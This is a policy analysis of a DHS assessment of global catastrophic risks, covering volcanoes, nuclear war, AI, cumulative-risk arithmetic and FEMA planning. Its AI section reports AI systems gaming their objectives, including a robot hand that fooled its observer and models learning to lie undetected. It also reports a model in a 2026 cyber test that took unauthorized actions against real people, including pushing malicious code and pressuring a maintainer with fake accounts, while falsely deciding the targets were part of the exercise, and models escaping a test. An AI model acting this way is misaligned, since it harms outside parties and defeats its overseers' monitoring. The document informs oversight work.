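Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting. They recommend better monitoring and evacuation, since warning signs may appear weeks or years ahead. Before the 1991 Pinatubo eruption, officials evacuated 85,000 people, which saved an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 lives. But the signs are unreliable, and officials might hesitate to act on them if that meant evacuating half a country.

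Evacuation would also protect only people near the volcano, while by the assessment's own figures most victims would starve later, many in other countries. Food reserves and ways to produce food with less sunlight could save them, but the assessment mentions these only briefly, as "replacement resources to sustain populations".

### What the assessment recommends

The assessment sorts countermeasures by the stage at which they work: preventing the event, stopping it from causing harm, reducing the damage, and helping people recover. DHS and FEMA can do little to prevent most of these hazards. NASA would have to deflect an asteroid, diplomats would have to negotiate arms control, and many governments and companies would have to cut emissions. DHS and FEMA can contribute much more to warnings, evacuation, shelter, supplies and recovery.

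In their summary, Willis and colleagues make five recommendations for managing the risks. They address all five to "the United States and other countries", and none to DHS or FEMA by name. Some clearly fit the two agencies' work better than others:

| Recommendation | Who would probably carry it out in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| Use comprehensive risk assessments in managing these risks | DHS and FEMA, with the Act's other federal partners |
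| Fund a coordinated and larger research program | Congress and the science agencies, with some help from DHS |
| Write plans and strategies where the evidence is adequate | FEMA for emergency plans; other agencies for prevention |
| Expand international dialogue and cooperation | Mainly the State Department |
| Adapt planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve | FEMA and every other agency that plans for these hazards |

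The right-hand column is inferred from the agencies' usual work because HSOAC left that information out. This omission makes the recommendations easy to agree with but hard to enforce, since no official has a deadline or a specific task. Congress could ask the Secretary which of the five recommendations DHS has accepted, but the assessment does not require the Secretary to answer.

The third and fifth recommendations matter most for the next task the Act requires, a strategy for meeting people's basic needs. FEMA does not know how much food Americans would lose in a nuclear winter, for example, but it could work out how long existing stocks would last if one, two or three harvests failed.

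## What the assessment says about artificial intelligence

The Act does not mention artificial intelligence. It comes closest in the last of its example threats, which the U.S. Code lists as "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". Congress did not define "emerging technologies", so the Secretary has to decide which ones to assess.

The sponsors clearly had AI in mind, and their statements describe two dangers. When Peters introduced the bill, a press release from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs warned of AI "being abused", meaning that a person uses it to do harm. The committee's report used the same words in December. The committee's press release about its August vote repeated the warning but also mentioned "AI systems gone awry", which suggests harm that nobody intended. That phrase is in the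 release's own text, not in a senator's quotation, and does not appear in the Senate report or the law. Portman's quotation mentions "runaway uses" of AI, which could mean either danger, and the law's phrase "intentional or accidental" covers both.

### AI as an amplifier of other dangers

Willis and colleagues treat AI differently from the other five hazards because it has no physical force. Unlike an asteroid, AI can do harm only through people, weapons and machines. They compare it to "pouring gas on a fire" and describe two ways it could lead to catastrophe.

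One risk is that somebody deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe. An AI system might supply information that the attacker lacks, or the attacker might exploit a weakness in an AI system that other people rely on. In one experiment, researchers corrupted a model by tampering with 0.1% of its training data. In another, stickers on a stop sign prevented a self-driving car's vision system from recognizing it.

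The other is that nobody intends any harm, but an AI system in an important role does something its users did not want. One cause is *specification failure*, in which developers train a system to score well on a measure that does not fully capture their goal. In 2017, for example, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked the same to the observer. Similarly, developers who train a system to be honest can punish only the lies they catch, so they may end up with a system that lies more skillfully.

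A *robustness failure* happens when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. Facial analysis programs trained mostly on lighter-skinned people misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Errors of either kind can be hard to notice because nobody can fully trace how a large model reaches its answers and because people tend to trust computers. One lawyer submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, after asking ChatGPT whether they were real. Errors can also be hard to fix, since retraining a model takes time and money and may only hide the fault.

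Willis and colleagues apply these ideas to five dangers:

| Danger | How AI could make it worse | Their reservations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | A faulty warning system convinces leaders that an attack is under way, or leaders trust AI to find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons in a first strike | AI setting off a weapon that no human meant to use is the least likely case |
| Pandemics | AI design tools help someone create a dangerous pathogen | The attacker would still have to make it in a laboratory |
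| Environmental damage | A system told to maximize crops clears forests because nobody built their value into its goal | AI could also help people make better decisions |
| Economic and social disruption | Trading errors spread faster than people can reverse them, or attackers deceive the software that runs a power grid | The outcome depends on how fragile and interconnected those systems already are |
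| Loss of human control | A system much more capable than people pursues its own goals and takes power and resources from them | No compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years |

The evidence for these risks is uneven. Economic disruption has a real but small precedent. In 2012, a fault in new trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in a day. For pandemics, the most detailed example is a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules, and it proposed new chemical weapons. This is weak evidence about pandemics because chemical weapons do not spread from person to person. A more relevant example is a study in which a language model suggested a cover story for illicitly obtaining a pandemic agent.

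Willis and colleagues think AI is about as likely as people are to cause a global environmental catastrophe, a likelihood they say "seems high as it is". In their climate chapter, however, they say there is a low chance that projected warming will threaten civilization. The AI chapter also covers other kinds of damage, such as draining groundwater, which could explain the difference, but they give no estimates to show whether it does.

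### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Willis and colleagues describe the risk from AI as "deeply uncertain", a technical term meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main causes interact, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. They see no reason to think that adding AI would make forecasting easier, because AI acts mainly through other dangers and nobody has a credible estimate of the probability of even nuclear war.

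The assessment finds "inadequate evidence" that AI would lead to a global catastrophe in the next 30 years. It is more dismissive of a takeover by superhuman AI, calling such scenarios "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". To support its claim that nothing compelling points to a takeover within 30 years, it cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models' sudden gains in ability are a mirage. Neither source supports the claim much, because a system need not be conscious to escape control, and gradual progress could take AI just as far as sudden progress.

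A lack of evidence that something will happen is different from evidence that it won't, and AI has no long historical record like the one for supervolcanoes.

The assessment reports surveys from 2016 and 2022 in which machine learning researchers gave a median chance of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. In a similar survey in 2019, the median was 2%. The questions were about the long run, so the answers do not show how much of the risk falls within 30 years.

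The assessment also cites a forecast in which 80 participants, almost certainly the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. That is about 25 times the assessment's estimate for a supervolcanic eruption over 30 years. Willis and colleagues treat this figure as evidence of expert opinion, not as their own estimate. They leave out the superforecasters' estimate, even though experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI.

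### The proposed safeguards

Most of the safeguards are meant to prevent a catastrophe. Developers could build safer systems, using criteria from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or pause development until safety research catches up. Once a system is in use, its operators should assess the risks in that setting, monitor how it performs, and be able to change or withdraw it. People should keep control of the most dangerous decisions, above all those about nuclear weapons. Willis and colleagues admit that nobody has settled how to do the monitoring, and they warn that companies may have too little incentive to be careful, because a company that profits from a model does not necessarily bear the losses its mistakes cause.

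The main federal measure the assessment describes is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It required developers to share safety test results with the government and directed DHS and other agencies to assess the dangers of AI in critical sectors. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than three months after DHS published the assessment.

Willis and colleagues mark response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because it could cause harm in so many undefined ways. This is the chapter's biggest weakness for FEMA, whose main job is response. It also conflicts with their argument that AI is dangerous mostly because it makes wars, pandemics and blackouts more likely. If so, plans for those events would also apply when AI contributes to them. FEMA's annex on power outages would be useful whether a storm or an AI system caused the outage. Planners might need to add some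 things, such as how to reach the public when fake official messages are circulating.

### How the chapter has aged

In 2024, Willis and colleagues described a debate about whether AI's rapid progress would continue, and did not take a side. The rapid progress has continued so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities used in AI research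 are also getting harder to measure.

Models do worse at work that takes judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The 2024 chapter mentions self-improving AI only as a possibility. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speedup. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used that estimate to forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. METR was much less certain than that forecast might suggest, and would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. Much of its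 evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

Automated AI research would not be a catastrophe in itself, but it is one of the ways Willis and colleagues imagined AI becoming superhuman. Their statement that no compelling evidence points to a takeover within 30 years is now hard to defend as written. Even so, a takeover may not happen in that time, since the forecasts could be wrong or people could keep control of very capable systems.

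An incident in July 2026 bears on the question of control. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of the 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

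In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers warned that false justifications like these could make AI systems harder to monitor.

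This supports what Willis and colleagues wrote about specification failures and hard-to-detect errors. It also means that AI acting against its operators' wishes is no longer only hypothetical, although the incident was nowhere near a global catastrophe and the model had fewer safeguards than usual.

In biology, the newer evidence mainly concerns the safeguards. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the data they use to train models of proteins. AISI found in October 2026 that this works, but that further training may undo it. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The 2024 chapter recommends monitoring AI systems and keeping the ability to withdraw them, but developers can do neither with copies on other people's computers. AISI has also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information.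 If they can, it would be harder to control who has those tools. These studies concern software, so they do not settle whether laboratory work is still as big an obstacle as Willis and colleagues thought.

Some of the chapter's judgments are too vague to test. Willis and colleagues wrote that the risks "might increase", depending on how much society prioritizes safety, and that AI's effect on the economy and government will depend on their weaknesses. They could instead have listed warning signs, such as a model attacking real targets during a test or a novice making a pathogen with AI's help, and explained how each would change their assessment.

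### What the government can do before 2033

The Secretary can reconsider AI before the next required report. The section of the U.S. Code that requires the assessment sets no date for it, and the section on reports does not forbid an early report. The Secretary and the Administrator could therefore commission an assessment of AI alone and send it to the same four committees. They would have to coordinate it with the Act's federal partners, including the Under Secretary of Commerce responsible for NIST. They would also need AI companies to cooperate, because the Act does not authorize them to demand data or test models.

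Other parts of the government already examine individual models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. The news site ArcaMax reported that President Trump later signed an executive order to establish voluntary reviews by federal agencies of new frontier models, the most capable kind.

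The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, also provides for private auditors. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Auditors can check whether a company follows its safety rules, a much narrower job than estimating how likely a global catastrophe is and how many people it might kill.

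Two bills would make federal oversight compulsory. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the Department of Energy to evaluate the largest AI systems before developers could release them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Secretary might have only hours to decide whether a model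 could cause a catastrophe. A new assessment under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act would be a good place to work out the criteria for that decision beforehand.

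## Whether the assessment contains what the law asks for

The U.S. Code lists nine things that the Secretary's report on global catastrophic risk must include. The 2024 assessment contains four of them and parts of two more. It has no estimate of the cumulative risk, no comprehensive list of threats and no recommendations for legislation.

| Required content | Judgment | Where the 2024 assessment deals with it |
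| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert estimates of cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences | Not met | Chapter 3 gives reasons for not relying on probabilities |
| Expert-informed analyses of the most concerning threats, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences "where reasonably feasible and credible" | Met | Chapters 4 to 9 |
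| A comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones | Not met | Chapter 1 limits the study to six hazards; chapter 3 concedes that others exist |
| Technical assessments and lay explanations of the risks | Met | Chapters 4 to 9 and a glossary |
| Factors that limit the Secretary's ability to assess the risk, and how to overcome them | Partly met | Chapter 3 and the hazard chapters |
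| A forecast of whether and why the risk will change significantly in the next 10 years, both qualitative and quantitative | Partly met | Chapter 10, without numbers |
| Proposals for assessing the risk better on an ongoing basis | Met | Chapters 3 and 10 |
| Recommendations for legislation, "as appropriate", to support assessing the risk | Not met | None among the five recommendations |
| Other matters the Secretary considers appropriate | Met | Optional; chapter 2, on ethics and the perception of risk, would count |

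A gap in the assessment does not prove that DHS broke the law. The duty falls on the Secretary, who could have sent the missing items to the four committees separately, though no such submission has become public.

Willis and colleagues did not set out to cover all nine required items. In chapter 1 they list six activities they undertook to provide the input FEMA had requested. Their list omits the cumulative estimate and the legislative recommendations, and it narrows the comprehensive list of threats to a set of scenarios "associated with the assessed threats and hazards". The gaps may therefore come from FEMA's request, and FEMA may have meant to fill them itself.

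### What the assessment covers

The hazard chapters meet the requirement for analyses of specific threats, even though several give no likelihood estimate of their own. The law requires estimates for individual threats only where such estimates are feasible and credible, and HSOAC could reasonably decide that an estimate for AI was neither. A stricter reader might object that the law requires analysis of the "most concerning" threats, while HSOAC used Congress's examples without checking whether they fit that description.

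To improve assessment, HSOAC recommends a larger federal research program and continued scanning for new threats. These proposals are broad, but the law does not specify how detailed they must be.

The assessment does not fully explain what limits the Secretary. It thoroughly covers gaps in the science, such as lost geological records and poor models of how volcanic ash and sulfur act together. But the law requires an explanation of limits on "the ability of the Secretary", and some of those are institutional. For example, the Act does not let the Secretary make an AI company hand over test results. In its list of activities, HSOAC changed the requirement to factors that limit assessments in general, and mentioned only future research as a remedy, although the law also mentions additional resources, programs or authorities.

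### Working out the cumulative risk

Congress attached the words "where reasonably feasible and credible" to the estimates for particular threats but not to the cumulative estimate. Courts usually presume that such a difference is deliberate. The more natural reading is therefore that the Secretary must give a cumulative estimate and then explain its weaknesses. Congress may have expected this to be difficult, since it also asked what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk "cumulatively".

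The arithmetic is simple if each hazard has a constant yearly chance and the hazards are independent. If a hazard has a yearly chance *p*, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 30 years is (1 − *p*)^30. Multiplying these results for all the hazards gives the chance that none of them happens. The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p₁)^30 × (1 − p₂)^30 × … × (1 − pₙ)^30

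The table below applies this to figures from the assessment, with one illustrative figure for climate change. HSOAC did not endorse most of these figures as its own estimates.

| Hazard | Yearly chance | Chance over 30 years | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid about 3 km across | 0.00001% | 0.0003% | Average interval of 10 million years |
| Supervolcano | 0.0067% | 0.2% | Average interval of 15,000 years |
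| Climate catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.3% | Illustrative |
| Influenza as deadly as in 1918 | 0.02% | 0.6% | Upper limit of a published estimate |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.034% | 1% | Toby Ord's 1 in 30 per century, spread evenly |
| AI catastrophe | 0.17% | 5% | Experts' forecast for 2050, treated as a 30-year figure |
| Large-scale nuclear war | 1% | 26% | Martin Hellman's central estimate |

The total is 31%, and most of it comes from nuclear war. Without nuclear war, the other six hazards add up to about 7%. The total therefore depends mainly on whose estimate of nuclear war one believes:

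| Source of the nuclear estimate | Nuclear war over 30 years | Total for all hazards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.83% | 8% |
| Experts in the same tournament | 3.4% | 10% |
| Hellman's low figure | 9% | 15% |
| Hellman's central figure | 26% | 31% |
| Hellman's high figure | 60% | 63% |

Supervolcanoes are among the hazards with the best evidence, but doubling their yearly chance would add only about 0.14 percentage points to the 31% total. A different guess about how a few governments will behave could double the total. If the superforecasters are right about nuclear war, AI becomes the largest risk in the total, and it is no better understood. Setting the AI figure to zero would then cut the total from 8% to 3%.

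These totals also mix disasters of very different sizes. Hellman estimated the chance of any large-scale nuclear war, while the tournament counted only catastrophes that killed at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people today. An influenza pandemic like that of 1918 would probably kill fewer. A proper estimate would first have to set one or more thresholds for deaths. It could give the chance of at least one event at each level of HSOAC's scale for deaths, which would estimate likelihood and consequences separately, as the law requires.

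Assuming a constant yearly chance is another simplification. It suits volcanoes but not climate change or AI, where the danger may grow. It can also mislead when nobody knows the true rate. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.3% or 3%. Putting the average, 1.65%, into the formula gives 39% over 30 years. Working out the two cases separately and averaging the results gives the correct answer, 34%.

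### When the hazards are linked

The hazards are not independent. AI might help start a nuclear war, in which case the table counts the same war twice. Chapter 10 describes other links, such as the shock of a very large asteroid impact setting off a supervolcano.

If the figure for each hazard already includes the disasters that other hazards cause, then however the hazards are linked, the chance of at least one event must lie between 26%, the chance of the most likely one, and 33%, the sum of all seven chances. That range is much narrower than the one produced by the disagreement over nuclear war.

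Dependence matters much more for the chance of two disasters together, even if neither causes the other. Take the table's figures of 26% for nuclear war and 1% for an engineered pandemic. If they are independent, the chance of both within 30 years is 0.26%. Now suppose that both depend on relations between the great powers, which are equally likely to be good or bad:

- With good relations, the chance of nuclear war is 6% and the chance of an engineered pandemic is 0.2%.
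- With bad relations, the chances are 46% and 1.8%.

The averages are still 26% and 1%, but the chance of both disasters rises to 0.42%, while the chance of at least one falls slightly, from 26.7% to 26.6%. A cumulative estimate that gave only the chance of at least one disaster would make the world look a little safer, although the worst outcome, the two together, had become 60% more likely. This is a good reason to estimate the consequences as well, because a country recovering from a nuclear war would be much less able to contain an epidemic.

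### Should anyone publish such a number?

HSOAC's main objection to probabilities, that the evidence is too thin, applies especially to a cumulative figure. In chapter 10, Willis and colleagues say that for every hazard except supervolcanoes and impacts from space, uncertainty prevents a reliable assessment of the potential for catastrophe or extinction. On that view, a cumulative figure would combine two fairly sound numbers with four unreliable ones, and the unreliable ones would determine the result.

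The calculation above supports this. A congressional aide who read "31%" would probably remember the number and forget that it rests mostly on one mathematician's estimate. Members of Congress might then quote it for ten years. People can also be unmoved by numbers. Chapter 2 cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argues that people respond less to each further increase in a disaster's scale. A description of how a famine would unfold might prompt more planning than a percentage would.

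But officials have to set priorities with or without a published number. Willis and colleagues come close to admitting that this takes probabilities. In their chapter on ethics, they note that approaches that don't weigh probabilities against outcomes may be less clear about which policies should come first. They also compare likelihoods themselves, in a pandemic chapter graph of the risk from natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics up to 2100. The curves rise at different rates, but the vertical axis has no numbers. The graph shows that the authors think natural pandemics are the most dangerous for now, but not whether they mean twice or a hundred times as dangerous.

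HSOAC's other objection is that the hazards are too different to compare by probability. This is an argument against ranking hazards by likelihood multiplied by consequences, and it does not really apply to the cumulative estimate. The law requires separate assessments of likelihood and consequences, and the cumulative estimate can be made without ranking the hazards.

A wide range, such as "between 8% and 63%, depending mainly on the chance of nuclear war", would address most of the worry about false precision because it is hard to mistake for a measurement. Congress could also use it to set research priorities, since the range would narrow with better estimates of nuclear risk but not of volcanic risk.

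The case for leaving the estimate out altogether is weak, because HSOAC could have met the requirement without calculating anything new about individual hazards. The law asks for "expert estimates", in the plural, and the 2022 tournament had produced some. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the tournament's overall forecasts for 2100 imply a 30-year chance of catastrophe of about 8% according to the experts and 4% according to the superforecasters, and a chance of human extinction of about 2% and 0.4%. Willis and colleagues cited this tournament for nuclear war, so they could have reported its overall figures too, with a warning about how far apart the two groups were.

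### The forecast for the next ten years

In chapter 1, Willis and colleagues say they will describe the likely change in risk over the next decade "both qualitatively and quantitatively". Chapter 10 describes it only qualitatively. It gives the direction of each change and the reasons for it, but not the size, so a reader cannot tell whether the changes are "significant", as the law requires.

Rough numbers were available for some of the hazards:

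- *Supervolcanoes.* The forecast is no change, which is already a number.
- *Natural pandemics.* HSOAC expects them to become two to four times as frequent by 2100. If the increase is gradual, it comes to about 10% to 20% in the first decade.
- *Nuclear war.* The tournament's experts gave a 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 and 3.4% by 2050. That works out at a little over 0.1% a year both before and after 2030.

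HSOAC concluded that nuclear risk is rising, but the expert forecasts it printed in chapter 8 suggest that the risk will stay about the same. The experts made those forecasts in 2022, and HSOAC may have had good reasons to disagree, such as the approaching end of the New START arms control treaty. But because HSOAC gave no number of its own, it did not have to notice or explain the disagreement.

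### Threats missing from the list

HSOAC treated the Act's examples as a complete list. Willis and colleagues write that the Act "narrowly identified" the six threats they cover. This is a misreading, because the U.S. Code introduces the threats with "Examples of global catastrophic and existential threats include". The separate requirement for a comprehensive list would also make little sense if Congress had already written one.

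Solar storms are the clearest omission. When Senator Peters introduced the original bill, a press release from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs described solar flares as unlikely but "exceptionally lethal". A press release about an earlier bill does not determine what the law means, but solar storms also fit the law's definition of threats, because a severe one could destroy critical infrastructure such as power grids. HSOAC knew about the danger, since it noted, in an example of how to sort countermeasures, that replacement high-voltage transformers take a long time to make.

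The assessment mentions several other candidates in passing:

- *Eruptions one size smaller than a supervolcano's.* A footnote says they happen once or twice every thousand years and would disrupt economies and the climate at least regionally. That is a 3% to 6% chance over 30 years, at least 15 times the chance of a supervolcanic eruption.
- *Large igneous provinces.* These are outpourings of more than a million cubic kilometers of volcanic material, but they can last for hundreds of thousands of years or more. HSOAC set them aside as a different hazard.
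- *Geoengineering.* Chapter 10 warns that large-scale attempts to alter the atmosphere could add to climate risk.
- *A permanent worldwide dictatorship.* Chapter 2 mentions this as one of Ord's examples of an existential catastrophe. It would not be an existential risk under the Act, but it could do significant harm to civilization.

Nanotechnology and dangers from deep space, such as a nearby exploding star, would also belong on a comprehensive list.

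The law did not require HSOAC to analyze solar storms in depth, because the Secretary has some freedom to decide which threats are the most concerning. But it does require a list of threats that includes "even those that may have very low likelihood". The assessment does not contain this list, since it covers six hazards and acknowledges that others exist. DHS has therefore not met this requirement unless it sent the committees a list separately.

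No list could include every conceivable disaster, so "comprehensive" must allow some judgment. A list of a few pages would probably be enough if it gave each threat a line or two and stated the test for inclusion. The Secretary could send that to the committees now rather than wait for the 2033 report.

### Recommendations for legislation

The law requires legislative recommendations only "as appropriate", so the Secretary may decide that none are needed. If so, the report should say that, because otherwise Congress can't tell whether anyone considered the question. None of HSOAC's five recommendations proposes a law, although the expanded research program it recommends would need money from Congress.

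This requirement is narrower than the Act's separate duty to recommend new preparations and powers for a catastrophe. It concerns only laws that would help the government evaluate and assess the risk, and the assessment's own findings suggest some:

- Congress could write into a statute the duty to share AI safety test results, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. A president cannot revoke a statute alone.
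- Congress could set NASA a new deadline for finding the smaller asteroids that are still undiscovered.
- Chapter 10 says there is no organized international effort to monitor supervolcanoes. Congress could fund an American contribution to one.

Congress could also amend the Act to set a threshold for what counts as a global catastrophe. Without one, the 2033 report will need its own threshold before it can estimate the cumulative risk, and its figure may not be comparable with other estimates.

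## Planning to keep people alive when states and the military cannot help

Section 7305 of the Act requires the Secretary to write a strategy for keeping American civilians healthy, safe and supplied in a catastrophe, and to include it in a catastrophic incident annex to every Federal Interagency Operational Plan. Almost four years after President Biden signed the Act, no such annex is publicly known, although FEMA has written other annexes that cover much of the same material.

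### What the strategy must cover

Under the U.S. Code, the strategy should provide for the basic needs of civilians caught in a catastrophic incident in the United States, and coordinate the response with state, local and tribal governments, companies and relief charities. It should encourage people and communities to prepare for themselves instead of relying on government relief, both "during periods of heightened tension" and after a disaster. The strategy should also develop partnerships with allied countries that could send relief.

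To serve those aims, the strategy must describe six things:

1. what the federal government should do to meet people's basic needs;
2. how it should work with state, local and tribal governments, the National Guard, police and other first responders, and charities;
3. how it should help people cope on their own, through alerts when the threat is high, better domestic supplies of essential goods, and campaigns explaining what help will be available;
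4. what it should do with allies, and which agreements it should seek from them;
5. how the strategy will work if several levels of critical infrastructure are destroyed or out of service for a long time;
6. which legal powers federal agencies should use.

Some of this work has to happen long before a disaster. The country cannot build up its supply of water filters after the factories have lost power, and an agreement with Canada or Japan could take years to negotiate. The annex would therefore have to include a program of peacetime preparation, which costs more than an emergency plan.

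### What planners must assume

Congress also told the planners to assume that the usual sources of help have failed:

- Disasters have destroyed or shut down multiple levels of critical infrastructure.
- The damaged sectors may include transportation, communications, energy, health care, and water and wastewater.
- State, local, tribal and territorial governments have been "equally affected or made largely inoperable".
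- The emergency is more than state, local and tribal governments can handle under the Stafford Act and other disaster laws.
- The armed forces are busy with a war or cyber conflict, or cannot add much to the response for some other reason.

FEMA's Response and Recovery plan already assumes that states are overwhelmed and have used up the help they can get from one another. States that have stopped functioning are a much harder problem, because the plan depends on them at nearly every step. Senior state and federal officials run the response together in a Unified Coordination Group. The federal coordinating officer finds out the state's goals and directs federal resources toward them. FEMA's *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025) likewise treats evacuation as a state and local responsibility, with federal help on request.

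A state government that has collapsed cannot choose the priorities or run the shelters. The President can declare some emergencies without a governor's request and, under a presidential directive, can put the Secretary in charge of managing an incident. But neither power replaces the thousands of local officials who know, for example, which nursing homes have no generator and which bridges can carry a truck.

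Long before the Act, FEMA's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) recognized that state and local authorities might be unable to set up or maintain a command structure. FEMA would then coordinate the response until they could take over. Congress may have had this document in mind when it titled section 824 of the U.S. Code "Enhanced catastrophic incident annex". The 2008 annex seems to treat the loss of local command as a problem at the start of a disaster, while the Act sets no limit on how long that loss might last.

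The assumption that the military cannot help conflicts most directly with current plans. The Response and Recovery plan assumes that coordination with the armed forces "will be necessary". In a long blackout, FEMA expects to get emergency generators from its own stocks, the Army Corps of Engineers, the Defense Logistics Agency and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the government. The Corps and the Logistics Agency are part of the Defense Department. Most of the Corps' employees are civilians, and the Act does not specify whether planners should count them as part of the unavailable military. The answer could determine who connects the generators at hospitals and water plants.

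FEMA's planning for an earthquake near Anchorage, Alaska, assumes that heavy cargo aircraft can land at a military base there and that the federal government is not handling another disaster of the highest level at the same time. Both assumptions are sensible for an earthquake, but a strategy under the Act would have to work without the first, and probably without the second.

The law requires planners to work with state governments and the National Guard, but also to assume that those governments barely function and the military is busy elsewhere. The best reading is probably that the strategy should use whatever partners survive, but still keep people alive if none do. Neighboring states might be able to help in a regional disaster, while a nationwide one might leave only charities, churches and local officials who could still get to work.

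The administration wants states to take on more disaster response, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Trump's FEMA Review Council published its final recommendations in May 2026. The first, as summarized in NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), is to equip state, local, tribal and territorial governments to lead, with the federal government in a supporting role. It includes standards for catastrophic planning and exercises. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Act, since stronger states would be less likely to collapse, but a plan led by the states still doesn't cover what happens if they fail.

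### The plans and annexes that already exist

FEMA listed four Federal Interagency Operational Plans in April 2024. There were five, one for each mission area, until FEMA combined the response and recovery plans in 2023. FEMA's *Updated Federal Interagency Operational Plans Released* (2016) announced a new edition of the mitigation plan and the first edition of the protection plan. FEMA does not release the prevention plan to the public because it contains sensitive law enforcement information.

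Most of the annexes belong to the Response and Recovery plan. FEMA has updated several of them since the Act became law, including the *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* and the *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023). It has also issued the *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025), which covers poisons made by living things.

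| Document | Date | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Plans* | | |
| Response and Recovery | March 2023 | Yes |
| Mitigation | August 2016 edition | Yes |
| Protection | August 2016 edition | Yes |
| Prevention | Not public | No |
| *Annexes to the Response and Recovery plan* | | |
| Biological incidents | May 2023 | Yes |
| Toxins addendum | February 2025 | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological incidents | May 2023 | Yes |
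| Power outages | January 2025 | Yes |
| Food and agriculture | In use by March 2023 | Yes |
| Oil and chemical incidents | In use by March 2023 | Yes |
| Evacuation support | 2025 | Yes |
| *Annex to the Protection plan* | | |
| Key leaders and special events | In use by April 2024 | No |

The trade publication Domestic Preparedness criticizes the hazard annexes for drawing only on the response plan and lacking clear links to the other mission areas. The Act would partly address this by putting the same strategy into every plan. The strategy suits mitigation, which could include protecting water systems and building up food reserves before a disaster, better than prevention, which is mostly about stopping terrorist attacks. For the prevention plan, the Secretary could perhaps satisfy the law with a short annex that refers to the main one.

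### How much of the strategy FEMA has already written

Of the published annexes, the one on power outages comes closest to what Congress asked for. It applies to outages from any cause, including storms, cyberattacks, solar storms and asteroids. The table compares the annex and the Response and Recovery plan with the six elements of the strategy.

| Element | What FEMA already has | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
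| Basic needs | Priorities for food, shelter, evacuation and medical care in a long blackout | Partly met |
| Work with others | Joint leadership with states, mutual aid, and roles for companies and charities | Mostly met, if the partners still function |
| Help for people to cope alone | A national alert system and public messages for outages | Partly met |
| Agreements with allies | A procedure for accepting foreign help | Partly met |
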